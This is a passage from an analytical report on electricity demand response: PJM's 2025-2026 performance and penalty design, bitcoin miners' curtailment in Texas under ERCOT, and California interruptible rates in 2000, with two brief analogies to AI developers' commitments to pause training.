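The two scoring methods almost agree here, although they gave very different results for Winter Storm Elliott. Most sites run near their summer peak on hot working afternoons, so measuring reductions from the peak or from the baseline makes little difference. The 67 percent figure is therefore one of the more reliable in PJM's record.

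FERC (2026), in an order on penalties, cites a more favorable PJM figure of 83 percent, which compares the cuts with the smaller, discounted amount of capacity that PJM credits to these users. The discount partly reflects the hours when PJM could not call on them, so it is a poor excuse for missing a call in the hours when PJM could.

The lowest score came on August 11, the day of the Baltimore outage. Users there cut 105 MW less than they had committed to, a shortfall about five times the load PJM had to shed. The missing cuts might have prevented the outage, depending on where in the city they were, but the totals aren't broken down by location. FERC staff credited demand response with 230 MW of relief that day. That is almost exactly what users had committed and nearly twice what Langbein counts as delivered, so it is probably the amount PJM requested.

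PJM paid $36.5 million for energy cuts in the June calls. The market monitor counted 25,796 MWh of cuts, so the payment averaged about $1,415 per MWh, very close to Langbein's $1,425. The monitor also estimates that full compliance would have cut another 11,046 MWh. At the same rate, users and their aggregators missed out on about $15.6 million in three days. Some may have had equipment that wouldn't stop or may not have received the message, but for many, running was presumably worth more than the payment.

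### Was the missing penalty to blame?

PJM was at first cautious about explaining why users had cut so little. Langbein told members in November 2025 that past performance had been "north of 90%", but *Summer power demand response performance in PJM 'well below' historic levels* (S&P Global, 2025) reported that the cause was still unclear. By the following spring PJM was proposing a penalty.

At that November meeting, Langbein told aggregators that a customer should not look at conditions on the grid and decide whether it was "economic" to reduce. The instruction suggests that PJM knew, or at least suspected, that users were calculating for themselves whether reducing was worthwhile. This is good evidence that the inequality describes how some users behave, but it does not establish how many of them would have behaved differently with $2,300 at stake.

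The previous year's tests, in which users scored 103 percent, can't settle that. They carried a penalty, but they were also much shorter than the calls, and a business can give up two hours of production far more easily than a whole afternoon and evening.

The utilities' results are a bigger problem for the theory. Utilities run some of PJM's demand response programs themselves, and independent aggregators run the rest. In the summer of 2025 the utility programs delivered 112 percent of their commitments and the aggregators 61 percent. Both worked under the same PJM rules and in the same heat, and neither faced a penalty. On June 24 the utilities had promised 549 MW and delivered 699 MW, while the aggregators had promised 3,504 MW and delivered 2,241 MW.

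So removing PJM's penalty did not by itself produce bad performance. A utility's tariff may contain its own charge for customers who fail to reduce, in which case they still faced a penalty and the result supports the idea that penalties work. Or the utility may operate the switch itself, for instance on home air conditioners, so that no customer has to decide during an emergency whether stopping is worthwhile. Good performance would then not depend on a penalty. The utility programs were also only about a ninth of the total, and may contain customers who can reduce more easily.

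Past results also give the theory little support. In 2019/20, when a call still opened an assessment interval, users delivered 78 percent. That is 11 points above 67 percent, far less than the 36-point gap between the tests and the calls. The 125 percent of 2022/23 can't be used here because idle sites inflated it. The remaining figures, 104 percent in 2012/13 and 94 percent in 2013/14, are from before PJM adopted its present penalties.

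The number of calls may also have contributed to the poor response. PJM called on these users on seven days between June 2025 and January 2026, the most in over 15 years according to Langbein. Many customers had signed up when payments came every month and calls were rare. The lack of any sign of fatigue over the summer doesn't rule this out, because a user who never expected a call would be as unprepared on the first day as on the fifth.

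The missing penalty probably lowered performance, since it removed more than half of the incentive and some customers were evidently weighing the costs. Measuring the effect directly would require comparing similar users in the same call, some with a penalty in their contracts and some without, but PJM doesn't publish results by contract.

A penalty would have done little during the January 2026 call if, as Monitoring Analytics concluded, many users could not cut their load in such cold. But it might have discouraged aggregators from signing up those users.

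### Losing next year's sales

PJM could also punish the poor performers of 2025 by limiting their later sales. For the auction covering the year from June 2027, it told aggregators whose summer performance was below 85 percent that it would reduce the amount of existing demand response they could offer.

In Langbein's example, an aggregator with a score of 70 percent has 300 MW to sell, in three groups of 100 MW. PJM had called on 155 MW of it, and after the reduction the aggregator may offer 263.5 MW. At that auction's price of $333.34 per MW per day, the lost 36.5 MW would have earned about $4.1 million.

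An aggregator that expects PJM to deduct missed megawatts from its future sales stands to lose availability payments, so it has a reason to push its customers to switch off now. But the incentive is weakened because the loss comes two years after the call and falls on the aggregator, whose customers may have moved to a competitor by then. Aggregators could also avoid the deduction by showing that things had changed, for example with new contract terms, new controls or signed statements from the customers that had failed to switch off.

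### The calls of July 2026

On July 2 and 3, 2026, PJM called on flexible loads across its whole territory during record demand. The customers' contracts pay them in return for "mandatory consumption cuts during emergencies", according to the Reuters report *Largest US power grid PJM orders emergency curbs* (McLaughlin, 2026). But PJM opened no assessment interval on either day, so nobody faced a penalty for missing the cuts.

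That was true even of the most urgent instruction. Baker recounts that at 5:36 p.m. on July 2, PJM told all flexible loads around Baltimore and Washington and in Dominion's part of Virginia to cut their power use immediately, without the usual 30 minutes to two hours of notice. The instruction lasted until 8:30 p.m.

The aggregators' forecasts for the two days, 6,113 MW and 5,037 MW, were later cited as if they were results. S&P Global reported them as PJM's estimate of "preliminary demand response performance".

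The meter data were due in mid-September, but PJM does not appear to have published a score based on them by early December. Enel (2026), a large aggregator, expected its customers to earn $10 million to $20 million in energy payments for calls between June 28 and July 5. At $1,425 per MWh over about 16 hours of calls, that would mean average cuts of roughly 440 to 880 MW from Enel's customers alone. A good deal of load therefore probably did switch off, but nobody outside PJM can yet tell whether it was closer to 60 or 90 percent of what was promised.

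PJM used demand response in both of September's hot spells (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Reviews September Hot Weather Operations*, 2026) and again on October 13 and 14, when much of the region's generating capacity was out for maintenance or repair. In *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality*, Souder (2026) counts nine days of calls in 2026 up to that point. With the six in 2025, that makes 15 days in two years, compared with eight in the decade from 2015 through 2024.

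### The penalty that starts in 2028

In April 2026, PJM asked FERC for permission to bring back a penalty, and FERC agreed on June 26. The penalty will apply from the delivery year that begins in June 2028. For each hour of an ordinary call, PJM will charge aggregators half the rate it uses in assessment intervals for every megawatt they fall short.

PJM bases the full rate on an estimate of what a new power plant would need to earn from the capacity market in a year, after its other income. It divides that yearly sum by 30, assuming 30 hours of emergencies. For the year from June 2027, the estimate is $186.74 per MW per day, so the full rate is 186.74 × 366 ÷ 30, or $2,278 per MWh, which Langbein rounds to $2,300. Half the unrounded rate is $1,139 per MWh.

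PJM's reasons for halving the charge were that ordinary calls may be twice as common as assessment intervals and happen when the grid is under less stress. FERC accepted these reasons and found that the charge would encourage users to be available "without being overly punitive".

A cap also limits an aggregator's combined penalties for ordinary calls and assessment intervals over a delivery year to one and a half times what the capacity would earn at the auction price. FERC argues that sellers won't offer capacity unless they know the most they can lose. The cap hardly matters at the half rate, because with the prices for the year from June 2027, a user would have to ignore about 148 hours of calls before reaching it.

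Langbein's invented group of three sites promises 6 MW for eight hours but loses its largest site at 4 p.m. It then falls short for five hours, by a total of 14.1 MWh. At $1,150 per MWh, the penalty is $16,215. With a capacity price of $250, the group's availability payment for the year is $503,700, and the penalty takes 3 percent of it. With a price of $100, the payment is smaller and the penalty takes 8 percent.

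A loss of 3 percent is trivial for the year's accounts, since the group would need 31 days as bad as that one to lose the whole payment. But the site that dropped out at 4 p.m. was deciding about one afternoon, when the penalty was $1,150 per MWh on top of the $1,425 it was already giving up. A penalty that is a small share of annual revenue can still change what a manager does, provided the manager values running at between $1,505 and $2,655 per MWh. PJM hasn't published an estimate of how many users fall in that range.

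### Earning the payment without switching off

The market monitor's objection concerns users well above that range. A 100 MW seller would be paid $11.2 million for the year from June 2027, and Monitoring Analytics calculated what percentage of that payment the seller would lose in a 12-hour call under different penalties.

| Performance in the call | Present rule | Half rate, from June 2028 | Full rate, assessment intervals | Penalty for failing a test |
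|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 30% |
| 50% | 0% | 6.1% | 12.2% | 60% |
| 0% | 0% | 12.2% | 24.4% | 120% |

A seller that ignores the call completely keeps nearly 88 percent of its money. The monitor concludes that a user could never respond to a call, pay the penalties and still profit.

That depends on how often PJM calls. At the half rate, about 98 hours of ignored calls would wipe out the year's payment. A user who ignored 30 hours, roughly the total for the summer of 2025, would keep about 70 percent. If PJM called on the same user for nine eight-hour days in one delivery year, the user would keep only about 27 percent, so pure freeriding would pay poorly but still not lose money.

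The contract therefore suits two kinds of customer. A cold store that can stay cold without power for a few hours will sign up and obey. A business that would lose $20,000 for every megawatt-hour it cut can also sign up, ignore every call and come out ahead in most years, and PJM would learn which kind of customer it had only during an emergency. A fine on an AI developer that broke a stop commitment would need to exceed the value of carrying on at the moment of decision, which could be very large for a leading developer in the middle of a big training run. It would also need to be big enough that a company with no intention of stopping had nothing to gain from making the promise.

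Under the penalties in the table, a user that can't cut its load would be better off with a real emergency than with a test. Failing a two-hour test can cost a seller 120 percent of its payment, while ignoring a 12-hour emergency call costs 12 percent. And under the rules FERC approved, PJM won't test a site that it has already called and scored that year, so a user called in an emergency would avoid the test.

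Part of the penalty money goes to other sellers that cut more than they promised. If sellers fall 120 MW short in some hour, the penalties come to $138,000. If other aggregators have cut 120 MW more than they promised, they share the full amount. If they have cut only 60 MW more, they share half, and the other half goes to the electricity suppliers that paid for the capacity. FERC regards the bonuses as an incentive to cut more than promised. But on a day like January 25, much of the money would probably have gone to aggregators whose customers happened to be shut. Monitoring Analytics would give all the penalty money to the suppliers.

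The monitor would also replace the penalty itself. A seller that failed a call would lose its daily availability payments on the missing megawatts from its last successful performance or test until its next one. Ignoring a call would then put much more of the availability payment at risk than it does at present. Suppose a user passed a test on September 15, ignored the call on January 25 and next performed on July 2. At the 2027 price it would lose 290 days of payments, about $89,000 per megawatt. The January call lasted four and a half hours, so each megawatt-hour it failed to cut would have cost it nearly $20,000.

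But the same rule could be weak during a heat wave. A user that obeyed a call on July 2, ignored one on July 3 and obeyed another on July 10 would lose eight days of payments. Spread over the eight hours it ignored, that loss is about $307 per MWh, only about a quarter of the half-rate penalty. The monitor's rule is harshest on users that go months between calls and mildest on those PJM calls several times in two weeks. With 15 days of calls in two years, closely spaced calls are becoming more common.

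FERC's order includes none of the monitor's calculations. According to FERC, Monitoring Analytics joined the case but filed no comments, and the only party that did was a coalition of PJM's industrial customers, which supported the penalty. They may have supported it because they buy capacity as well as sell it and want the cuts they pay for, or because a charge this size doesn't worry them much.

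PJM has a reason to be cautious about harsher penalties, which might drive away users who usually switch off when asked. Its July 2026 auction already fell thousands of megawatts short of the region's needs. Sellers could normally ask for a higher price to cover the added risk, but *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) reports that the auction ended at the maximum PJM allows. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy told Howland that even at that price the system was failing to "stimulate demand response". While the availability payment is stuck at the cap, any increase in the penalty makes the contract less attractive.

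## Responding to prices or to emergencies: bitcoin miners in Texas

Some users need none of the payments or penalties described in the last section, because they stop whenever power becomes too expensive. In Texas the best-known example is bitcoin miners, companies that run warehouses of specialized computers. The computers compete for newly issued bitcoin by rapidly guessing numbers. Miners can stop within minutes and restart later because they have no batch to scrap or furnace to reheat. ERCOT (2024) reported that large loads, many of them mines, cut more than 2,000 MW on their own initiative when prices are high. On average, less than 20 percent of these loads' capacity was committed as reserves.

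This makes the miners' record easy to misread. A mine that is off during a shortage may have obeyed a call to stop, or its owner may have shut it down an hour earlier to save money, and the meter readings would be the same. Distinguishing curtailment from price response requires knowing whether the mine would have kept running without the call. Outsiders can rarely determine this for a factory, but they can come close for a mine because the value of what it produces is public.

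### What a miner earns per megawatt-hour

Miners measure their work in hashes, each of which is one guess. A terahash is a trillion hashes, and a petahash is a thousand terahashes. The industry quotes its revenue as a "hashprice," the dollars a miner can expect per day from one petahash per second (PH/s) of computing power. Hashprice rises with the price of bitcoin and falls as more machines start mining.

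Suppose a machine uses 30 joules of electricity per terahash. One megawatt is a million joules per second, enough for about 33 PH/s. At a hashprice of $50, that earns $1,667 a day, or $69 an hour. A megawatt uses one megawatt-hour in an hour, so the value of running is about $69 per MWh. In general:

value of running = 41.7 × hashprice ÷ joules per terahash

This is the miner's break-even price for power, leaving aside costs such as rent that stay the same when the machines stop.

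| Hashprice ($ per PH/s per day) | 30 joules per terahash | 20 joules | 15 joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $56 | $83 | $111 |
| 50 | $69 | $104 | $139 |
| 100 | $139 | $208 | $278 |
| 150 | $208 | $313 | $417 |

The bottom row reflects a period when mining was more profitable. Majumder (2026), in *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners*, uses $150 as the reference value for Texas mines in 2021 and 2022. More recent figures from Texas are much lower. According to *Expected Revenue, Risk, and Grid Impact of Bitcoin Mining* (2025), ERCOT's March 2025 outlook put the break-even at $80.26 per MWh and assumed that mines would drop to about 5 percent of their maximum load above that price. Nicholson and colleagues, the consultants who reviewed demand response for ERCOT, report that the most price-sensitive loads often cut their use above roughly $70. In ERCOT's data,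 mines reacted only weakly below about $50 and clearly above $88. One would expect such a spread from a mixture of old and new machines.

Texas prices in a shortage are far above these levels. In August 2023 the price peaked at about $4,000 per MWh, nearly 60 times the $69 in the first example. In 2025 the price in ERCOT's central zone exceeded $200 for only about 45 hours (178 quarter-hours), so a miner that shut down for all of them would lose about half a percent of the year's output.

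Some miners with fixed-price contracts can resell power they have already bought, so the market price still affects whether mining is worthwhile. Majumder cites about $30 per MWh as a typical contract price for large Texas miners. The Ohio plant in the last section, which paid a fixed $80, saved only $80 by not using a megawatt-hour. But when the market price is $4,000, a miner that can resell gives up $4,000 by using a megawatt-hour that cost it $30. The first term in the last section's inequality is then large enough to make stopping worthwhile, even with no payment for reducing and no penalty.

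### Riot's August

Riot Platforms owns a 450 MW mine at Rockdale, northeast of Austin. In August 2023, when Texas was extremely hot, the company cut its power use by more than 95 percent in periods of peak demand, according to *Riot Announces August 2023 Production and Operations Updates* (2023). It mined 333 bitcoin that month, down from 410 in July, and reported $31.7 million in credits, more than in all of 2022.

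| Income in August 2023 | Who paid | What for |
|---|---|---|
| $24.2 million in "power credits" | TXU, Riot's electricity supplier | Power that Riot had bought in advance and did not use |
| $7.4 million in "demand response credits" | ERCOT | Standing ready to cut load |
| $8.6 million in bitcoin sales | Buyers of 300 bitcoin | Bitcoin |

CNBC reported that Texas had paid Riot Platforms $31.7 million to shut down, and local outlets such as ABC13, in *ERCOT paid Bitcoin miner $31.7 million to reduce energy usage* (2023), named ERCOT as the payer. In *Riot Responds to Recent Inquiries Regarding Its Power Strategy* (2023), the company called CNBC's headline "sensational and inaccurate" and said that only about $7 million had come from ERCOT, which bought reserves from it in a competitive auction. Riot compared this money to an insurance premium and said it was less than 1 percent of what ERCOT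 spent on such reserves. The other $24 million came from TXU as credits toward future bills.

Riot was right about who paid, but it had contributed to the confusion. A footnote to its August announcement described the company selling power back "to the ERCOT grid." In the next month's announcement, *Riot Produces 362 Bitcoin in September 2023* (Riot Platforms, 2023), Riot changed the buyer in that footnote to "its utility provider." The Texas Tribune's *Texan Bitcoin miners profit by using less electricity* reports that Riot later removed from its website the statement disputing the headline.

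The same mix-up appears in accounts of an earlier month, July 2022. Earthjustice's *Cryptocurrency Mining in Texas* (2023), a critical account by an environmental law group, attributes about $9.3 million of Riot's income that month to ERCOT's reserve program, when ERCOT had asked the mine to stop for less than three and a half hours. But Fortune (2022) quoted an analyst, Lucas Pipes, who estimated that most of the month's $9.5 million came from selling power at high market prices.

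Riot would almost certainly have switched off in August 2023 even without ERCOT. Riot said it released 84,000 MWh, so the TXU credits average about $288 per MWh. A machine using 30 joules per terahash would earn more than that by mining only if the hashprice were above $200. Compared with July, Riot mined 77 fewer bitcoin in August, worth about $2.1 million at August's average price, while its credits rose by $23.9 million. Part of the drop in bitcoin may reflect luck or stronger competition, and Riot's count leaves out the lost output of other companies' machines that it hosts, but neither could plausibly close a gap of that size.

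The $7.4 million, by contrast, is an availability payment like the Ohio plant's. To earn it, a mine has to keep some machines running so that ERCOT can switch them off. Riot therefore earned its two credits in different hours or from different parts of the site.

### How reliably mines respond to prices

ERCOT could treat miners as a kind of automatic reserve if they all behaved as the arithmetic suggests, but its staff have found mixed results. Springer (2023), in *Integrating Large, Flexible Loads*, examined 18 large flexible loads from October 2022 to August 2023 and counted how often each had cut its use in five-minute intervals with high prices. The most responsive load did so in 97 percent of those intervals and the least responsive in 37 percent. The average, weighted by size, was 79 percent in the four summer months that set transmission charges and 48 percent in the rest of the year.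 Larger loads responded less well than smaller ones.

Neel (2024), in *Large Load Interconnection Status & Analytics Update*, repeated the exercise for 23 loads between September 2023 and February 2024. Neel estimated break-even prices of about $140 to $310 per MWh, based on the S21, an efficient mining machine, and counted a load as off if it was using less than a fifth of its recent maximum. The loads responded much better when prices were above $1,000 than when they were near break-even. Failures to switch off clustered at the worst times of day, which were the evening in summer, as solar output faded, and the morning and evening peaks in winter.

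Some of this may have innocent causes. A miner may have no right to resell its power and so no reason to care about the market price, or its manager may have been slow. *ERCOT Experience With Flexibility in Large Loads* (Springer, 2023) reports that ERCOT did not know the loads' contracts or the prices at which each load would stop. In 2023 there were still 27 days on which at least 350 MW of large loads stayed on with prices above $500. Staying on did not break any contract to respond to prices, and Springer's and Neel's reviews mention no fines.

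Mines' response to prices can also cause trouble. When a large power plant fails, the price jumps and hundreds of megawatts of mines may stop within five minutes. ERCOT's dispatch software doesn't account for this, so supply exceeds demand and the grid's frequency rises. The price then falls, the mines come back and the price may jump again. ERCOT keeps a small pool of fast-adjusting plants, called regulation, to absorb such swings. In the first eight months of 2023, large loads' power use changed by more than the pool's entire capacity in 155 five-minute intervals.

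ERCOT's control room has to guess whether the mines will stop. It may face an emergency if it counts on them to stop and they don't, and it pays for power plants it doesn't need if it assumes they will keep running and they stop. Springer would prefer more of these loads to submit the price at which they will stop, so that ERCOT can dispatch them as it does generators.

### The four summer peaks

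Many mines respond most strongly to the Texas transmission charge, which depends on a customer's use in four summer quarter-hours, not on the market price of power. In 2025 the rate was $68.55 per kilowatt per year, or $68,550 per MW. A mine that draws one megawatt through all four quarter-hours uses one megawatt-hour in them, so it pays the equivalent of $68,550 per MWh for that power, far above any shortage price Texas has had.

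Nobody knows in advance which quarter-hours will count towards the charge, so a miner has to stop during many that turn out not to. A mine that shut down for four hours on 24 hot days would lose 96 hours of output, worth about $6,700 per MW at $69 per MWh, and could avoid a charge about ten times as large. *An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets* (Majumder, Aravena and Xie, 2024) estimates the yearly charge for a 500 MW mine that runs through the peaks at $29.8 million. Earthjustice says that Riot avoided up to $27 million in 2022, which is consistent with a 450 MW mine at the same rate.

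Majumder's later study measured the effect with confidential hourly data from ERCOT. Between noon and 7 p.m. in the summer months, mining load was about 9 percent lower in 2021 than it would otherwise have been, and about 39 percent lower in 2022. These are averages over all summer afternoons, including mild ones when no miner expected a peak. The cuts are deeper on afternoons when miners do expect one, though Butler warns in an ERCOT forecasting presentation that they aren't always consistent. Grid Status points out in *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes* that when enough users cut their load during the quarter-hour they expect to be the peak, it may no longer be the peak.

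The charge also rewards people for stopping at the wrong time. Demand usually peaks around 5 p.m., when solar farms are still producing. The grid is under more strain a few hours later, when solar farms have stopped and homes are still hot. Nicholson and colleagues studied 24 high-demand days in the summer of 2024. Price-sensitive users of all kinds cut an average of 3,509 MW between 4 and 5 p.m., but only 1,331 MW in the hour when demand minus wind and solar output was highest, usually between 7 and 9 p.m.

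### Selling reserves

Mines also sell ERCOT the right to cut them off. In 2025, large users of all kinds provided just over 40 percent of Responsive Reserve Service, the product that a relay can trigger. The price averaged about $2.70 per MW for each hour on standby. A megawatt sold in every hour of the year would have earned about $24,000, roughly a third of what avoiding the four peaks was worth.

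Miners have taken over much of the market for the Emergency Response Service, supplying 64 percent of what ERCOT bought for the winter of 2025/26. ERCOT spends a fixed $75 million a year on the service, so it buys more when offers are lower. From one winter to the next, the price for weekday mornings fell from $26.87 to $11.92 per MW per hour, and the amount bought rose from 1,450 to 2,668 MW.

That is less of a bargain if the mines would have been off anyway. ERCOT staff found that 60 percent of the resources in this program had already cut their load when ERCOT called on them on September 6, 2023, the last time it used the service before the consultants wrote. Nicholson and colleagues worry that an operator who sees 2,668 MW on the books will expect the full amount of relief, as PJM's operators did at Christmas 2022. A miner also loses little by promising to stop when it would stop without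 being paid, so it can underbid a factory that would lose much more by stopping. The factory may then leave the program, leaving ERCOT with cuts that are mostly in its forecast already. The consultants suggest clarifying what sellers must do after a call and considering whether to claw back payments when they don't perform. Collins (2026), in *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response*, told ERCOT's board in April that the program's pricing needed fixing.

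### What the mines did in emergencies

During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, the Rockdale mine belonged to Whinstone, a company that Riot bought later that year. The Texas Tribune, citing an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, reports that Whinstone received $125 million for selling power back. State regulators had held the price at its cap, then $9,000 per MWh, for about three and a half days. At that price, $125 million pays for about 13,900 MWh, or an average of 165 MW over the whole period. ERCOT was ordering up to 20,000 MW of load shedding at the time, so if the reported sum is right, the mine's contribution was less than 1 percent of the cuts imposed on other Texans. The hourly data that ERCOT later gave Majumder begin in January 2021 but at first cover only West Texas, so they don't include Rockdale during the storm.

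There is even less evidence for Winter Storm Elliott, in December 2022. ERCOT did not call on its emergency reserves, and Majumder's data stop on December 12, more than a week before the storm. Some of the drop in load was involuntary. The cold damaged one of Riot's buildings, and 17,040 of its machines were still offline the following August. Metered data would count those machines as a reduction too.

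The emergency of September 6, 2023 is the best test, because ERCOT issued calls. The evening was hot and solar output was fading. According to the American Public Power Association, the grid's frequency fell from 60 to 59.77 cycles per second between about 7:10 and 7:25 p.m., and ERCOT declared an EEA 2. It had already called on its Emergency Response Service. ERCOT (2023) recorded a manual instruction to users selling reserves, which covered 1,099 MW and lasted from 7:23 to 8:17 p.m.

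That night a bitcoin newsletter, TFTC (2023), said miners had "reacted within seconds" to prevent blackouts. The timeline doesn't support this. Reserve sellers' relays are set to act at 59.7 cycles per second, and the frequency never fell that far. ERCOT therefore had to tell these users to stop, which they have up to ten minutes to do. Much of the other load was already off before ERCOT's call, as the 60 percent figure shows. Miners probably helped that evening, mostly by being off before the emergency began. ERCOT's published total for the reserves also includes other industrial users, so the miners' share is unknown.

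Four months later, during Winter Storm Heather, ERCOT could only ask for cuts. On the morning of January 15, 2024, it appealed to everyone in Texas to save power, and Neel found that some large flexible loads did not respond. The next morning the response was about 300 MW greater. The Texas Tribune's *Limiting crypto helped the Texas power grid weather a heat wave* (2022) reported that, in an earlier heat wave, ERCOT had told reporters miners were under no obligation to answer such appeals. In the same article, Lee Bratcher, head of the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, said miners switch off both because it is right and because the market rewards them for it.

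Miners' largest measured reduction by far came during Winter Storm Fern. ERCOT (2026) estimated that mines cut about 4,100 MW at the morning peak on Monday, January 26, 2026, while oil and gas operations cut about 4,200 MW, steelmakers 420 MW and other data centers 170 MW. Without any reductions, demand would have been 84,558 MW, so mines lowered it by nearly 5 percent. The estimate for mines exceeds the 3,977 MW peak that ERCOT recorded that month for the large loads it had approved under its newer process, so it presumably includes many older or smaller mines.

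None of this was a response to an emergency call. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports no emergency alert or appeal for conservation. The industry's explanations also point to money. Users of Luxor, a service that combines the computing power of many miners, cut their consumption by about half because of high power prices, according to a company statement quoted by Gizmodo (2026). Matthew Sigel, an analyst at the investment firm VanEck, told Blockspace (2026) that most of the mines that had stopped would earn more by staying off than by mining. MARA (2026), a mining company, presented a 12,000 MW drop in mining worldwide as relief for grids in the storm. ERCOT's figure is about a third of that, and the global figure comes from the bitcoin network, not meters, so it can't show where the machines were or why they stopped.

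### Who bears the cost

Miners say they buy power that nobody else wants and give it up when demand is high. Bratcher told the Texas Tribune that mines can use surplus power at night and switch off on very hot or cold days. Riot said its August cuts had lowered prices for consumers, which is plausible, since cutting demand by 450 MW when power is scarce can lower the market price considerably. Samantha Robertson of Bitdeer, another mining company with a site at Rockdale, said the company was "just playing by those rules" that other industries use.

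Critics reply that the mines earn money by relieving strain they create. Mandy DeRoche of Earthjustice called the rewards "lucrative and unfair." Ed Hirs, an energy economist at the University of Houston, asked why he couldn't get $5 per kilowatt-hour for switching off his own power. Households in Texas programs typically get one-time bill credits of $25 to $85. Earthjustice also cites a BloombergNEF forecast that peak power prices would rise by about 30 percent if peak mining demand roughly tripled.

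Much of the disagreement comes from different comparisons. A mine that stops helps the grid a great deal compared with one that keeps running, but it gives no relief compared with a grid that had never connected it, because the demand it removes is its own. On the second comparison, the 4,100 MW cut during Fern only returned the grid to where it would have been without any mines. Miners can answer that their demand during the rest of the year pays for power plants that are then available in a storm, but this depends on whether investors built anything because of them.

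The reserve payments are probably the weakest part of the critics' case. Earthjustice counts at least $60 million paid to five Texas facilities since 2020, a small sum beside the nearly $1 billion that Riot says ERCOT's reserve program handled in August 2023 alone. Mines also seem to need little extra regulation. ERCOT's 2024 estimate for 4,479 MW of large loads works out to an average of 12 MW of additional upward regulation and 15 MW downward, though the need is greater late in the evening.

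The complaint about transmission is stronger. The lines cost the same whether or not Riot is running in four particular quarter-hours, so when it avoids its share, other customers pay it. Customers with peaks below 700 kilowatts, including every household, can't do the same, as Moorty explained in another ERCOT presentation. Lower peaks could eventually save Texas from building some lines, but a mine that uses the network for the other 8,700 hours of the year gets most of the benefit of the lines and pays almost none of the cost. Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law on large loads, Texas regulators have been reviewing whether to keep the formula.

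In 2023, Earthjustice reported that $86 million of Whinstone's $125 million from Winter Storm Uri was still unpaid and that Texas utility customers would cover it.

### When bitcoin is dear or power is cheap

Until now, power prices and the danger to the grid have mostly risen together, so mines acting in their own interest have done roughly what ERCOT needed. A harder test is whether they switch off in an emergency when mining is still profitable.

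Miners respond less to power prices when bitcoin revenue is high. Majumder measures this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in mining load for each 1 percent rise in the power price. When hashprice was low (at the 25th percentile of the study's data), the elasticity was about −0.5, so a 10 percent rise in the power price went with about 5 percent less mining. At the median it was about −0.3, and at the 75th percentile it was close to zero. Majumder and colleagues found no short-run link between bitcoin and miners' power use in 2022, but they compared that use with an index of bitcoin's recent price momentum, which is a poor measure of how much mining pays. The later study is the better guide because it uses hashprice itself and more data. Its data are totals for whole zones, which may hide large differences between companies.

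Majumder's near-zero elasticity describes prices around the point where mines begin to shut down, so it doesn't imply that miners would ignore a price of $4,000. A 30-joule machine would be worth running at that price only if hashprice reached about $2,900, or 19 times the study's reference value. A severe shortage should therefore shut down most mines even when bitcoin is very expensive. The risk is in tight hours before an emergency is certain, when prices are perhaps $100 to $400 and ERCOT would like the mines to stop, but the machines are still making money. Owners who convert their sites to hosting AI computers may gain much more from running, which would raise the price at which they stop.

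Likewise, if an AI company pauses a model that was losing money, the pause says little about whether it would stop a profitable one.

Prices can also fail to reflect how serious an emergency is. On February 15, 2021, while ERCOT was cutting off power to homes, the market price at times fell to about $1,200 per MWh, and state regulators ordered it raised to the cap. Even $1,200 was enough to stop any mine in the table above. Local emergencies are a bigger problem. Texas loads generally pay an average price for a large zone, so a shortage caused by one overloaded line may hardly change what a mine pays. During Fern, the failure of a power plant in central Texas overloaded the lines between San Antonio and Houston, and ERCOT had to bring in backup generators although the state as a whole had enough power.

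This may matter next in Far West Texas, where many mines are. In *Far West Load Growth and Transmission Timing Issues*, Woodfin (2026) told ERCOT's board that demand there may grow faster than the lines that supply it. Even if the mines respond to high prices, ERCOT may have to shed load locally on nights with little wind, especially when lines or power plants are out of service. The Emergency Response Service may not solve this, because ERCOT buys it without regard to where in the state the users are. Nicholson and colleagues suggest considering a separate zone for Far West Texas, so that ERCOT could pay for cuts in demand there.

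## Opting out: paying the penalty, exemptions and leaving the program

A bitcoin mine usually stops in a shortage because power then costs more than the mine can earn by using it. Most other flexible loads have no such reason to stop, and their contracts nearly always leave them some way to keep running. An opt-out is any permitted way for a user to avoid cutting its power use. Users also avoid cuts in ways the rules forbid, and the rules may differ between grids.

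| How the user avoids reducing | Example | Do the rules allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps running and pays the penalty | Southern California Edison, 2000 | Yes in California; PJM requires the cut even when no penalty applies |
| Claims an exemption or a planned outage | Customers' own generators in MISO | Yes, if the rules list the reason |
| Registers in a form that escapes calls or charges | Aggregators in California, 2020 | Yes |
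| Promises more than it can cut | Southern California Edison, 2000 | Edison accepted such promises; PJM makes a company officer certify that it reasonably expects to deliver |
| Decides that the emergency isn't serious enough | PJM, 2025 | No |
| Leaves after a hard season | Pacific Gas and Electric, 2000 | Yes, once a year |

Until April 2001, it was in dispute whether customers could ignore a call and pay the penalty instead. Caliber One, an insurer with policies for Edison's customers, asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) whether a customer who willfully did so was breaking its contract. The CPUC's *Decision 01-04-006* (2001) ruled that it was not, and that a customer could weigh safety and cost, keep running and pay. But the commissioners objected to customers insuring themselves against the penalty, because an insured customer could take the discount with no intention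 of stopping. They required everyone on an interruptible rate to declare, under penalty of perjury, that they had no such insurance.

PJM does not allow its customers to keep running during a call, although Langbein's reminder of November 2025 suggests that some were doing so anyway. Customers who ignored a call in PJM in the summer of 2025 paid no penalty. Edison's customers in California were allowed to keep running in 2000, but it cost them $7,000 per megawatt-hour.

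### A discount that rarely cost anything

California's three large private utilities began offering interruptible rates in the mid-1980s. Customers got about 15 percent off their bills for agreeing to cut their use within 30 minutes of a call, up to a yearly limit. The CPUC's *Energy Division's Report on Interruptible Programs and Rotating Outages* (2001), written during the state's power crisis, compares the two biggest programs, run by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern California, and Edison, which serves much of the south.

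| | PG&E | Edison |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly discount per MW | $84,000 | $86,000 to $118,000 |
| Penalty per MWh not cut | $4,200 to $8,400 | $7,000 |
| Yearly limit | 30 calls or 100 hours | 25 calls or 150 hours |
| Calls, 1992 to 1997 | 12 | 0 |
| Calls in 2000 | 20 | 20 |
| Average cut in full calls, 2000 | 490 MW | 1,213 MW |
| Average shortfall in those calls | 19 MW | 636 MW |

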